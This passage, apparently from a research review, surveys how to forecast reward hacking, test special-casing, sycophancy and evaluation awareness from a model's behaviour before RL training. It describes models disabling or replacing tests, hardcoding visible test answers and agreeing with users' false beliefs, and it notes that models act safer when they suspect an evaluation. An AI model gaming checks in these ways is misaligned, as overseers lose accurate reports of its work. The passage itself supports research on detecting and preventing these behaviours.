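Nine of the 18 checkpoints had some success before GRPO, and all nine improved. Ranking them by pass@64 gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by score after training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The correlation for pass@1 is 0.97. Of the nine checkpoints with no observed success, eight stayed at zero. The exception was the Gemma checkpoint that had solved a few of the training problems.

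The second measurement added little. All three models that had learned both operations separately could perform each one almost perfectly, but only Gemma improved without seeing worked combinations. The models that had learned one operation and then seen 300 combinations scored close to zero on the other operation alone. They lacked a necessary skill by Qu's scheme, yet GRPO improved all of them. They could evidently use the second operation within a full solution but not in the format of the test. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing individual steps improves on a forecast from complete solutions.

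For problems with no observed success, Qu suggests that it could be more informative for the auditor to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and measure how often it finishes the rest. If a model never solves a five-step problem but finishes it 60 percent of the time after seeing two steps, it probably has trouble choosing those first two steps or carrying them out. The developer could then add examples of how to begin, or start training from partly solved problems, and measure pass@k again before starting a full run.

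## Do base rates forecast reward hacking and test special-casing?

Pass@k counts every rollout that the grader accepts, including those that pass without doing the task. Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. In programming, it often takes the form of test special-casing, where the model writes code that passes the particular tests without solving the general problem. Developers want to forecast these behaviors because they can be nearly absent before training and appear in most rollouts afterward.

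### A reward for one arbitrary word

Using a hidden word is about the simplest reward hack one can study. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted reinforcement learning, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, for a story about an ancient forest. Each run gave a hidden reward for using one word that the prompt never mentioned. A program can detect a word without error, and every word earned the same reward, so the runs differed mainly in how often the model used the word before training. Training lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

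| Rewarded word | Base rate | Hits, if the sample was 640 | Steps until half of the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 |

The third column is inferred. All six percentages match 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 hits in 640 samples, and 640 is five batches of 128.

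If that is right, the sample can't distinguish the frequencies of the three rarest words. The 95 percent Wilson interval is 0.03 to 0.88 percent for one hit in 640 and 0.16 to 1.37 percent for three. If two equally common words had four hits between them, the split would be 3 to 1 or more uneven 62.5 percent of the time. Yet "Tuesday" took more than twice as long to spread as "copper" or "ocean".

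It may really have been rarer, or it may have fit the stories badly. Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than 5 percentage points, because the model started writing a different kind of story. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a forest story can easily contain a copper key.

Prime Intellect also concludes that the relationship between base rate and delay flattens below 1 percent, but the table suggests that it steepens. Each halving of the base rate added about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", and about 12 between "midnight" and "copper". The only flat stretch is between "copper" and "ocean", whose base rates could easily be the same.

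The data do not show that a hack can grow no matter how rare it is, because every word in the table appeared in the initial sample. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in 12,800 rollouts, while a one-in-a-million behavior would have a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at least once. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues also saw a rare, useful action become rarer, because training on ordinary games discouraged it. Nothing comparable discouraged the hidden word, which earned reward in every story.

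### Which growth law fits the takeoff times?

These runs are a good test of the growth laws because the reward for the behavior stayed the same throughout. The predictions below give the number of steps each law needs to get from the base rate to 50 percent, with the speed set so that "forgotten" takes the observed 11 steps.

| Word | Observed steps | Constant growth in log-odds | GRPO, very large groups | Softmax policy gradient |
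|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 18 | 18 | 27 | 47 |
| Ocean | 44 | 24 | 51 | 147 |
| Copper | 45 | 26 | 62 | 218 |
| Tuesday | Just over 100 | 29 | 88 | 431 |

The constant-rate law fits "midnight" but not "Tuesday". Even if the true rate of "Tuesday" were at the bottom of its interval, this law would have brought the word to 50 percent before step 40. The softmax law predicts too slow a rise for all four words, and for "midnight" this holds even if the word's true rate was at the top of its interval.

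The law for GRPO with very large groups comes closest, with errors of up to about 50 percent. It assumes that the behavior alone decides the reward, which was apparently true for these stories, and that training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. In groups of ordinary size, growth is even slower while most groups contain no example of the behavior, which could explain why "Tuesday" came later than this law predicts.

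This evidence is only suggestive, because there is just one takeoff time per word and the base rates are so uncertain. But it fits the general pattern that rare behaviors take longer than the optimistic law implies and much less time than the pessimistic law implies. Prime Intellect says a run costs less than a dollar, so someone could repeat the experiment ten times for each word, with several thousand initial samples, and get a far better answer.

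### The same word with a different task

In the other experiments, the model had a task with checkable rules, such as writing about the benefits of exercise in exactly five sentences, without commas, using no word more than three times. The reward combined a visible score for the rules with a hidden one for the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompt the same and changed how the rules counted toward the visible score.

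| Visible score | How it behaved in training | Steps until half the responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All rules must hold | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | At 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | At 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

All five runs began with the same model and prompt, so "silver" had the same base rate in each, yet the takeoff time varied by a factor of two. When every rollout gets the same visible score, whether 0 or 1, the hidden word accounts for all the differences in reward within a group. If the visible score varies, however, a good response without "silver" can earn more reward than a bad one with it, and the word's advantage is smaller relative to the spread of rewards.

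This explains the first three rows better than the last two. The visible score could improve in both of the slower runs, yet they took off 19 steps apart, so some of the spread in the table may be due to chance.

A rule that conflicts with a hack can help the hack spread. When Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", the word "silver" spread more readily, even though it contains a "v". The rule excluded so many other words that the visible score soon stopped improving, which left the hidden reward as the easiest one to earn.

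Instructions had a similar effect. The 1B model took off at step 64 with no extra instruction, but at step 41 when the prompt told it not to write about metals or metallic colors. A 3B model took off at steps 66 and 53, respectively. The instruction may have raised the initial frequency of the word "silver". Counting the word in samples from each prompt before training would test this.

### A few cheating examples in the fine-tuning data

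Hacks in programming tasks are less artificial. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown arithmetic puzzle into a small coding task with one file for the puzzle and another for the test. The model can earn reward by solving the puzzle or by altering either file so that a wrong answer passes. A separate program checks each answer against the original puzzle, so the researchers could count hacks exactly.

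The fine-tuning data consisted of 15,599 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, that had passed the test. About 1.2 percent of them, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it occasionally did when it couldn't find a correct answer. These solutions stayed in the data because the filter only checked whether a solution passed the test.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied GRPO to eight models without this fine-tuning. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers sometimes call models at this stage "base", but most are instruction-tuned releases, so the result is not about raw pretrained models.

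After the fine-tuning, hacking rates were still near zero when reinforcement learning began. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to hack before, ended up hacking in 85.0 percent of rollouts at temperature 1 and 96.3 percent at temperature 0. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate also rose sharply. But the rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, even though they were trained on the same examples.

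The best evidence that the cheating examples mattered is an experiment without them. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on only the clean solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout the run, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles without hacking.

They also varied the share of cheating examples in a dataset of 2,000 solutions. Three smaller models began hacking sooner with 10 or 20 percent than with 5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80 percent hacking with all three mixtures, so a larger share only made it get there faster. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19 percent hacking with the 5 percent mixture, compared with 45 to 52 percent with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B had barely hacked after training on nearly 200 cheating examples among 15,599, but it hacked often after training on 100 among 2,000.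 The proportion of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number, as one would expect if fine-tuning works by setting a base rate.

The examples also influenced which hack the model used. The fine-tuned 7B model almost always disabled the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. The 3B model that learned without examples changed the puzzle to match an answer it could reach. An auditor who searched only for altered tests would have missed the 3B model's hack.

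### From 0.09 percent to most rollouts

Some hacks become common without any planted examples. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from the programming-practice site LeetCode. A flaw in the grader lets a submission replace the tests with lenient ones. In the group's first runs, in 2025, the model did this or attempted it in 0.09 percent of rollouts before training. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, it hacked in about 79 percent of rollouts on held-out problems, and in another 14 percent it solved the problem but also tried to replace the tests.

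The "base model" in these results is Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model, with its thinking mode off. The pretrained checkpoint is Qwen3-4B-Base. The 0.09 percent figure therefore does not measure how common the hack was after pretraining alone.

Each training step used 256 rollouts, so even if the hack's rate had stayed at 0.09 percent, it would have appeared about once every four steps, or about 18 times in the first 80. An audit of 1,600 rollouts would have had a 24 percent chance of missing it.

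*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this loophole and a second one in 325 runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. In one comparison, the model that hacked more before training took longer to reach onset. Even with the same starting model, onset varied with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem, and it also differed between repeated runs of the same recipe.

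They simulated the training instead. For each problem, the simulator stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack, or neither. It draws a simulated group of rollouts, scores each against the others as GRPO does, and adjusts the probabilities on every problem. The size of these adjustments, including how much a hack on one problem raises the probability of hacks on others, comes from earlier real runs.

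Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict the median onset of hacking for eight recipes for the 4B model. Its predictions were off by 11.3 percent on average. Predicting the median of five real runs from five other runs of the same recipe gave a larger average error, 23.5 percent, which shows how much chance affects onset. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, possibly because hacking never became dominant and the analysis set onset to the end of the run. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error would be 12.9 percent.

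The simulator still needs a base rate, the starting rate of hacking, for every problem. For the main loophole, the researchers took 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 problems, about a million in all. The simulator also needs reference runs in the same environment, so it can't forecast a loophole that those runs never exposed. Adding it to an audit provides a way to account for the training recipe. In simulations and then in real training, new problem orders chosen with its help delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four ordinary orders.

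### Models that barely learned to hack

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The group tried many versions of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

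The group then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35 percent. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 percent. A model's hacking rate on request is therefore a poor substitute for its base rate under the ordinary prompt. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's weaker tendency to hack without being asked explains its slow learning.

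Qwen models are not consistently safer than GPT-OSS models. Qwen3-4B hacked readily with the LeetCode loophole, and GPT-OSS failed to learn hacking in another experiment. In that experiment, reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models at the UK AI Security Institute. They first fine-tuned all four on about 70,000 invented documents that described three hacks. This taught the models about the hacks but mostly didn't make them more likely to hack before reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models had started from checkpoints without any post-training, whereas OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models. The difference may therefore come from the stage of training as much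 as from the model family.

### Why near-zero counts came before both outcomes

In these experiments, a low starting rate preceded both runs that ended with many hacks and runs that ended with almost none. The most obvious difference is whether the model had access to a loophole. In the 2025 runs by Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B finished with a hacking rate of 79 percent when the loophole was open. When they closed it, so that the hack no longer earned reward, the same checkpoint with the same base rate finished at about zero.

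Access also depends on how many problems one exploit works on. The LeetCode loophole worked on every problem, so each success reinforced a behavior that was useful on all of them. EleutherAI's 26 exploits each worked only with their own flawed grader, so learning one helped on only a fraction of the problems. This may have slowed Qwen's learning of the exploits as much as its low tendency to use them did.

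Hacking has a larger reward advantage on harder problems. A working hack always passes, while honest attempts in the LeetCode experiments initially passed about 20 percent of the time on hard problems and 49 percent on easy ones, so the hack's advantage was about 80 percentage points on the hard set and 51 on the easy set. Wong and colleagues found that hacking emerged in all of their unmonitored runs on the hard set and in 60 percent of those on the easy set, where it also began about 70 steps later.

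Deng and colleagues found that putting easy problems first made hacking start sooner than many other orderings did. They suggest that this leaves the hard problems bunched together late in training, when few honest solutions compete with the hack.

The prompt can also affect whether a model learns to hack. Golechha and colleagues ran training with a prompt that described the hacks and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. Because of a configuration mistake, the models fine-tuned on the documents also received this prompt, which allowed an unusually clean comparison. The GPT-OSS models had not learned to hack from the documents alone, but they did when the prompt was added.

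The starting rates may also have differed more than "near zero" suggests. If a model copied the proportions in Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data, it would cheat in 1.2 percent of rollouts, and 9.2 percent of groups of eight would contain a hack. If it cheated in 0.01 percent of rollouts, only 0.08 percent of groups would. Both cheating rates look like zero on a graph that runs up to 100 percent, but GRPO would train on groups containing a hack more than a hundred times as often at the higher rate. A useful audit would report the number of hacks per ten thousand rollouts instead of calling the rate "near zero".

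### Which loophole comes first?

A grader often has several weaknesses, and a developer may need to know which one to fix. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, scored each pattern by combining how often the model produces it with how often the judge accepts it. The first pattern to be exploited had the highest score in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred. It ranked first by the judge's acceptance rate alone in 6 of those runs.

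The researchers then blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, which did not change which pattern won. Blocking the one with the highest combined score delayed exploitation and moved it to another pattern. They also planted two patterns in fine-tuning data, at 3 to 3.8 percent, so that a prediction from one factor alone would be wrong. The combined score correctly predicted the winner in all six runs and the window in which exploitation would begin.

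The softmax equation predicts this for the start of a run. The forecast applies only to the first exploit. A pattern that the judge accepts more often can still take over later if the model keeps producing it.

### Counting special-casing

Special-casing is harder to count than a hidden word because a sincere but buggy solution can also pass a few tests. EleutherAI measured hacking by comparing a weak grader's verdicts with a secure one's, and many of the apparent hacks were sincere attempts with bugs that the weak grader's tests missed. Counting these attempts as hacks would inflate the base rate and mix two behaviors that training may affect differently.

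In the second loophole that Deng and colleagues studied, the prompt includes a few example tests, and code earns full reward even if it passes only those. The researchers count a rollout as a hack if it passes every example and fails every other test. Before training, ordinary faulty programs were fairly common among these hacks, and programs with the examples' answers written in were much rarer. Yet the written-in answers came to dominate, so a forecast based on frequency would have been wrong. They likely took over because they work on any problem with visible examples, while a faulty program passes by luck and only on some problems.

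Special-casing can also increase on tasks that were not part of training. Khalifa and colleagues tested their Countdown models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and used a language model to look for answers copied from the visible tests. Among Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's solutions that passed those tests, the share flagged as hacks rose from 4 percent in the original model to 41 percent after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3 to 38 percent. The language model's labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels.

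These percentages exclude solutions that failed the visible tests, so they are not base rates over all rollouts and can't be used directly in a growth law. The models had learned to tamper with a puzzle's files, but on HumanEval they wrote special cases instead. This shows a gap in the audit, because measuring the reward advantage of tampering on the puzzles would not have forecast special-casing on other programming tasks.

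### A warning sign during training

A developer who can't get a usable count before training can look for signs that hacking is about to spread. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three loopholes. At intervals during training, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones, and asked it whether each solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what allowed it to pass. Two other language models graded the answers. The probe score is the share of solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

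The score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Hacking reached a sustained 25 percent about 40 steps later. The threshold was descriptive, chosen to summarize these runs, so the 40-step lead is not a tested alarm. A more useful comparison groups 200 checkpoints from before that point by their current hacking rate and their probe score. The table gives the hacking rate 20 steps later:

| Hacking rate now | Low probe score | Middle probe score | High probe score |
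|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high probe score but little visible hacking went on to hack more than checkpoints with a low score and several times as much hacking. Evidently, the score helps predict later hacking even when the current hacking count is known. Some of the difference could come from timing, because the score rises during training and high-scoring checkpoints may be further along. Comparing checkpoints from the same step in different runs would help rule this out.

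Beigi and colleagues also switched to grading with the complete tests at about step 180 of a run, when 40 percent of rollouts were hacks. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent, while the probe score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25 percent in 22 steps, compared with the 164 steps it had taken to reach that level in the original run.

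The researchers connect this fast return to knowledge of the loopholes, which the probe could still detect. But the growth laws could explain at least part of it more simply. The hacking rate had fallen from 40 percent to 3 percent, which is still more than 30 times the 0.09 percent at which Qwen3-4B started in the LeetCode experiments. If the 14B model first started at a similarly low rate, its second takeoff should have been much faster even if it had kept no special knowledge of the loopholes.

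## Can sycophancy, hedging and deception be forecast?

A program can detect a disabled test or a hidden word, but it can't reliably tell whether a response flatters, hedges or misleads. Other language models usually label these behaviors and often supply the rewards too, so their errors can affect both the measured frequency of a behavior and the estimate of how much training will reward it.

The most direct test comes from Reflection, Beam's developer. Reflection trained one version of the model, called the alignment teacher, for safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection measured each behavior's frequency and reward advantage g on a few dozen scored groups of rollouts from the SFT checkpoint, and fitted the learning constant κη to a single completed run. It then forecast both the rise in reward and the growth of particular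 misbehaviors. The evidence for the reward forecasts is much better than for the misbehavior forecasts.

### Forecasting the reward

For the average reward R, Reflection used the equation

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

where σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. Reward rises fastest when rollouts on the same prompt get very different scores, and stops rising when they all get the same score. Across 318 training runs, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. A forecast from the pass@k ceiling alone managed 0.46. Squaring these gives the share of the variation that each forecast explains, 62 percent and 21 percent.

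An invented example shows why the ceiling does worse. Take three tasks with right-or-wrong rewards, a learning constant of 0.01 and a run of 20 batches:

| Success rate at the start | Room below the pass@64 ceiling | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89.9 points | 6.8 points |
| 50% | 50.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% | 5.0 points | 3.4 points |

The first task has the most room to improve before it reaches the ceiling, but a short run doesn't get close to the ceiling. The reward equation ranks the second task higher because its rollouts differ more from one another.

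The 318 runs are good evidence that the spread of rewards helps predict gains in reward, but they don't show which behaviors produced those gains. The correlation of 0.79 also doesn't show that the predicted gains were the right size, because a correlation can be high even when every prediction is double the actual gain.

### Forecasting misbehavior

For behaviors, Reflection used the softmax growth law from the worked audit, in which the log-odds rise by about 2κηgπ(1 − π) per batch. Suppose a misbehavior appears in 20 percent of rollouts, the learning constant is again 0.01, and the run lasts 600 batches. The equation predicts a rise to 47 percent if g is +0.5, and a fall to 11 percent if the developer changes the reward so that g becomes −0.5.

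Reflection reports that the equation correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that target unnecessary markdown and templated responses. This is encouraging, but the result is self-reported and has no success rate to compare with the 0.79. The equation also covers only misbehavior that a grader already detects, and a grader that easily spots markdown may miss a misleading answer.

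The forecasts also started from a checkpoint that Reflection had fine-tuned on some examples of the desired behavior for each principle it trained with reinforcement learning. This fine-tuning partly determined the starting frequencies, so the result provides little evidence about forecasts from raw base-model samples.

The success of the reward forecasts also doesn't support the behavior equation, because the reward and behavior equations follow different growth laws. The replicator equation, with each advantage divided by σ_R, leads exactly to the reward equation. The behavior equation has an extra factor of π from the softmax law. The two should agree when the behavior is simply solving the problem, but they don't. For a problem that the model solves 1 percent of the time, the reward equation predicts that the success rate will rise about 50 times as fast as the behavior equation predicts.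 At 50 percent, the difference is only twofold.

### How long does a forecast last?

Another set of forecasts from SFT samples was accurate early in training but failed later. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) tested predictions of how training would respond to several edits to a reward model. One outcome was "gold reward", a separate score that stands in for real quality. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked six training variants by their change in gold reward almost correctly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.89. In a replication planned in advance, the early forecast was accurate again, but the late ranking reversed, with a correlation of −0.60.

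Three real upgrades to a reward model were easier to predict. The researchers fixed their forecasts before training, and gold reward rose under every upgrade, as forecast, without a later reversal. They also applied the method to 13 earlier reward patches whose results they already knew. For each patch, they scored 256 SFT samples per prompt, calculated how much the patch changed each score, and took the covariance of this change with the outcome of interest. The correlations for gold reward were only 0.28 to 0.51.

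A forecast can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. After edits to the reward for headers, the change in the model's behavior matched the forecast at first, but by step 200 it was two to three times as large as forecast. One possible reason, based on the growth laws, is that a covariance measured at the start gives the initial speed, but under the softmax law, change speeds up as a behavior's frequency moves toward 50 percent.

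### Does fine-tuning already decide safety behavior?

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning leaves most safety behavior unchanged, in which case there would be little to forecast. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with pretrained versions that researchers fine-tuned on Gemini's SFT data. The production versions had also been through the later stages of training.

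The comparison covered a wide range of behaviors. Among other things, the researchers measured:

- how often a model made the wrong choice in an ethical dilemma;
- how often it noticed that it was in an evaluation;
- how often it refused harmless requests or gave unsafe answers to harmful ones;
- how often it cheated when asked to speed up a program;
- how it responded to 50,000 anonymized user prompts.

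The SFT-only and production models gave very similar results. The researchers had not expected this and caution against assuming it holds for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* cites this work and Cairns's *SFT Also Drives Safety Eval Results in Olmo 3* (2026) for the finding that most safety-relevant behaviors are already present after SFT. Reflection agrees that the SFT checkpoint is predictive but adds that a behavior's frequency can change dramatically during reinforcement learning.

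The Gemini and Beam results are compatible if the measured behaviors earned no reward advantage in Gemini's later training, because Beam's equation predicts that such behaviors will stay at their SFT frequency. Testing this explanation would require measuring each behavior's reward advantage under Gemini's own rewards, but Google DeepMind compared only the resulting models. The Beam results do contradict the stronger claim that SFT determines safety behavior regardless of the later reward. Countdown-Code also contradicts this claim, since hacking in one model rose from near zero after SFT to most rollouts.

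Commenters on Google DeepMind's post raised other explanations. One suggested that Gemini's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, in which case another company's training could change behavior much more. Others asked how much pretraining contributed before SFT and whether the experiment used the same SFT data and settings as production. Similar averages can also hide changes that cancel out, such as a model becoming safer on some prompts and less safe on others.

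Auditors should compare every forecast with a forecast of no change. On Gemini, predicting that each behavior would stay at its SFT frequency would have done well. A more complicated forecast is useful only if it identifies which behaviors will change in frequency.

The auditor still has to sample the checkpoint, because reading the SFT data isn't a reliable substitute. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, a follow-up from Google DeepMind, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behavior from the data often works surprisingly poorly. It covers three "hereditary" traits of SFT-only Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

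### What survives later training, and what doesn't

Early safety training also persisted in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026), which trained tool-using models first for safety and then for helpfulness. This result was contrary to earlier work. Plaut used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses and doesn't need new rollouts to score, so the growth laws for reinforcement learning don't apply directly.

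OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* offers a closer parallel. It compares models trained on documents about aligned behavior with models trained on documents about misaligned behavior, leaving out safety training to isolate the documents' effect. The differences lasted through a lot of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, at least in multiple-choice questions and chat, but were less consistent when the models acted as agents. This is roughly what one would expect if rewarding correct answers provided little incentive to change chat behavior.

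These behaviors can change a good deal when the reward targets them. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added a small share of conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness and humility to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, which covered deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, among other things.

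In the same experiment, training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking and deception tests. The standard audit, which would measure reward advantage on the health prompts, could not have directly predicted this. Predicting it would require estimating how much updates on one kind of prompt change behavior on another, much as Huang and colleagues measured the coupling between solution methods.

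### Evaluation awareness in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 allows a more detailed check because its developer, Ai2, releases checkpoints from every stage of training. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, counted how often the model wrote that it might be in an evaluation. SFT raised this frequency substantially, DPO made it collapse, and reinforcement learning raised it again. The frequency roughly doubled from Olmo 3 32B Think to Olmo 3.1 32B Think, which differs only in having about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

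Reinforcement learning began after DPO, so the DPO checkpoint is the right one to sample. An auditor who sampled the SFT checkpoint instead would have started from a baseline that was far too high. The doubling also shows that safety-relevant behavior can keep changing during reinforcement learning, though the evidence covers one behavior in one model family.

Bharadwaj and Kirk think that SFT raised evaluation awareness because the SFT data contained examples of it, particularly on safety prompts. They leave open why reinforcement learning also raised it. An auditor could start by comparing the rewards of rollouts that mention being evaluated with those of rollouts on the same prompt that don't. If the rewards were equal, the increase would probably be a side effect of some other behavior that earned reward.

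Evaluation awareness can also distort forecasts of other behaviors. Earlier work by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that evaluation awareness makes models look safer in tests. If a model refuses harmful requests more often when it mentions a test, its refusal rate will be higher in an audit than in ordinary use. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that this difference tended to grow during reinforcement learning, though it varied a lot between checkpoints. Two checkpoints could therefore have the same refusal rate in a test but different rates in ordinary use.

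Researchers have also forecast the effects of Olmo's DPO stage, using the training data instead of rollouts. Ai2 describes a Goodfire method that predicts, before a full run, which behaviors preference training will strengthen or suppress. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* predicted changes in the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with a Spearman correlation of 0.741. It compared the model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected responses, then measured how far the difference pointed in the direction associated with each value.

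But most of the change in values came from the model refusing less often, and the researchers think their method was probably just detecting that. Any audit that forecasts dozens of social behaviors and reports one correlation could have the same problem. If honesty, caution and politeness all appear in refusals, a single correct guess about refusals will look like many successful forecasts.

### Sycophancy

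Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies. The definition excludes mistakes that the model would make anyway. An auditor can tell sycophancy from such mistakes by asking the same question with and without the false belief.

By the covariance theorem, training makes a model more sycophantic when agreement earns more reward than correction. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models gave agreement more reward on a "nontrivial fraction of prompts" in benchmark datasets. They describe these reward gaps as common and report that the gaps changed the model's behavior in every configuration they tried.

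Overall sycophancy can rise even when the reward favors correction on most prompts. Suppose a model agrees with 20 percent of false beliefs, and the reward favors agreement on 30 percent of prompts and correction on the rest. If training raises agreement to 60 percent on the first group and lowers it to 10 percent on the second, the overall rate rises to 25 percent. An audit therefore needs the starting rate and the size of the reward gap on each prompt, not just the share of prompts where the reward favors agreement.

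Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to the people who compare responses for the reward model's training. The usual model of such comparisons, called Bradley–Terry, turns the probability P that people prefer one response over another into a difference in reward:

$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If people choose the agreeing response 60 percent of the time, the difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Suppose, for simplicity, that all agreeing responses to a prompt earn one reward and all corrections earn another. The optimum under a KL penalty then multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β:

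| Agreement at the start | At β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 5.5% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a very sycophantic model when the penalty is weak. Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly disappears when the model is sure of its answer whatever the user thinks. In the lower row, where the model is confident, agreement still becomes more than 50 times as common under a weak penalty, so the protection is only partial.

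They also propose a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief. In the notation of the odds formula, a penalty of

$$\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

exactly cancels the multiplier m₁/m₀ on a prompt, so agreement stays at its starting frequency. In the simplified example, this is the 0.41 that the raters' preference had added. The auditor can estimate m₁ and m₀ from the same scored rollouts that produced the forecast. In practice, the penalty also depends on a judge that can recognize both the user's belief and the model's agreement with it.

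### Hedging and abstention

Beam's developers wanted the model to decline factual questions when it didn't know the answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the rewards as 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering earns a higher expected reward than declining only when the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. On average, declining earns 0.2 more than answering a question the model gets right 30 percent of the time, and 0.3 less than answering one it gets right 80 percent of the time. The useful forecast is that the model will learn to decline some questions and answer others, as with the forward and backward reasoning that Krishnamurthy and colleagues planted.

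The initial model rarely declined to answer, so training would have had very little to reinforce. Reflection therefore introduced the behavior through SFT, with examples that were about two-thirds abstentions and one-third correct answers. These examples made up less than 1 percent of the alignment teacher's SFT data.

The examples came from an earlier Beam checkpoint already trained with reinforcement learning on such questions. The developers sampled it 16 times per question at six levels of reasoning effort. They took abstentions from questions where the checkpoint mostly declined and never answered correctly, and correct answers from questions where it was mostly right and never wrong. This tied the examples to what Beam knew, whereas a list of generally difficult questions could have taught it to decline things it knew or to guess at things it didn't.

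Reflection then chose the training questions with a method much like a base-rate audit. It scored 16 responses to each candidate question and discarded questions whose responses all received the same reward. It sorted the rest into five bands by average reward and drew equally from each. In the low-reward bands, it kept only questions with at least one abstention, because a group of responses must contain both abstentions and wrong answers for GRPO to teach the model to abstain.

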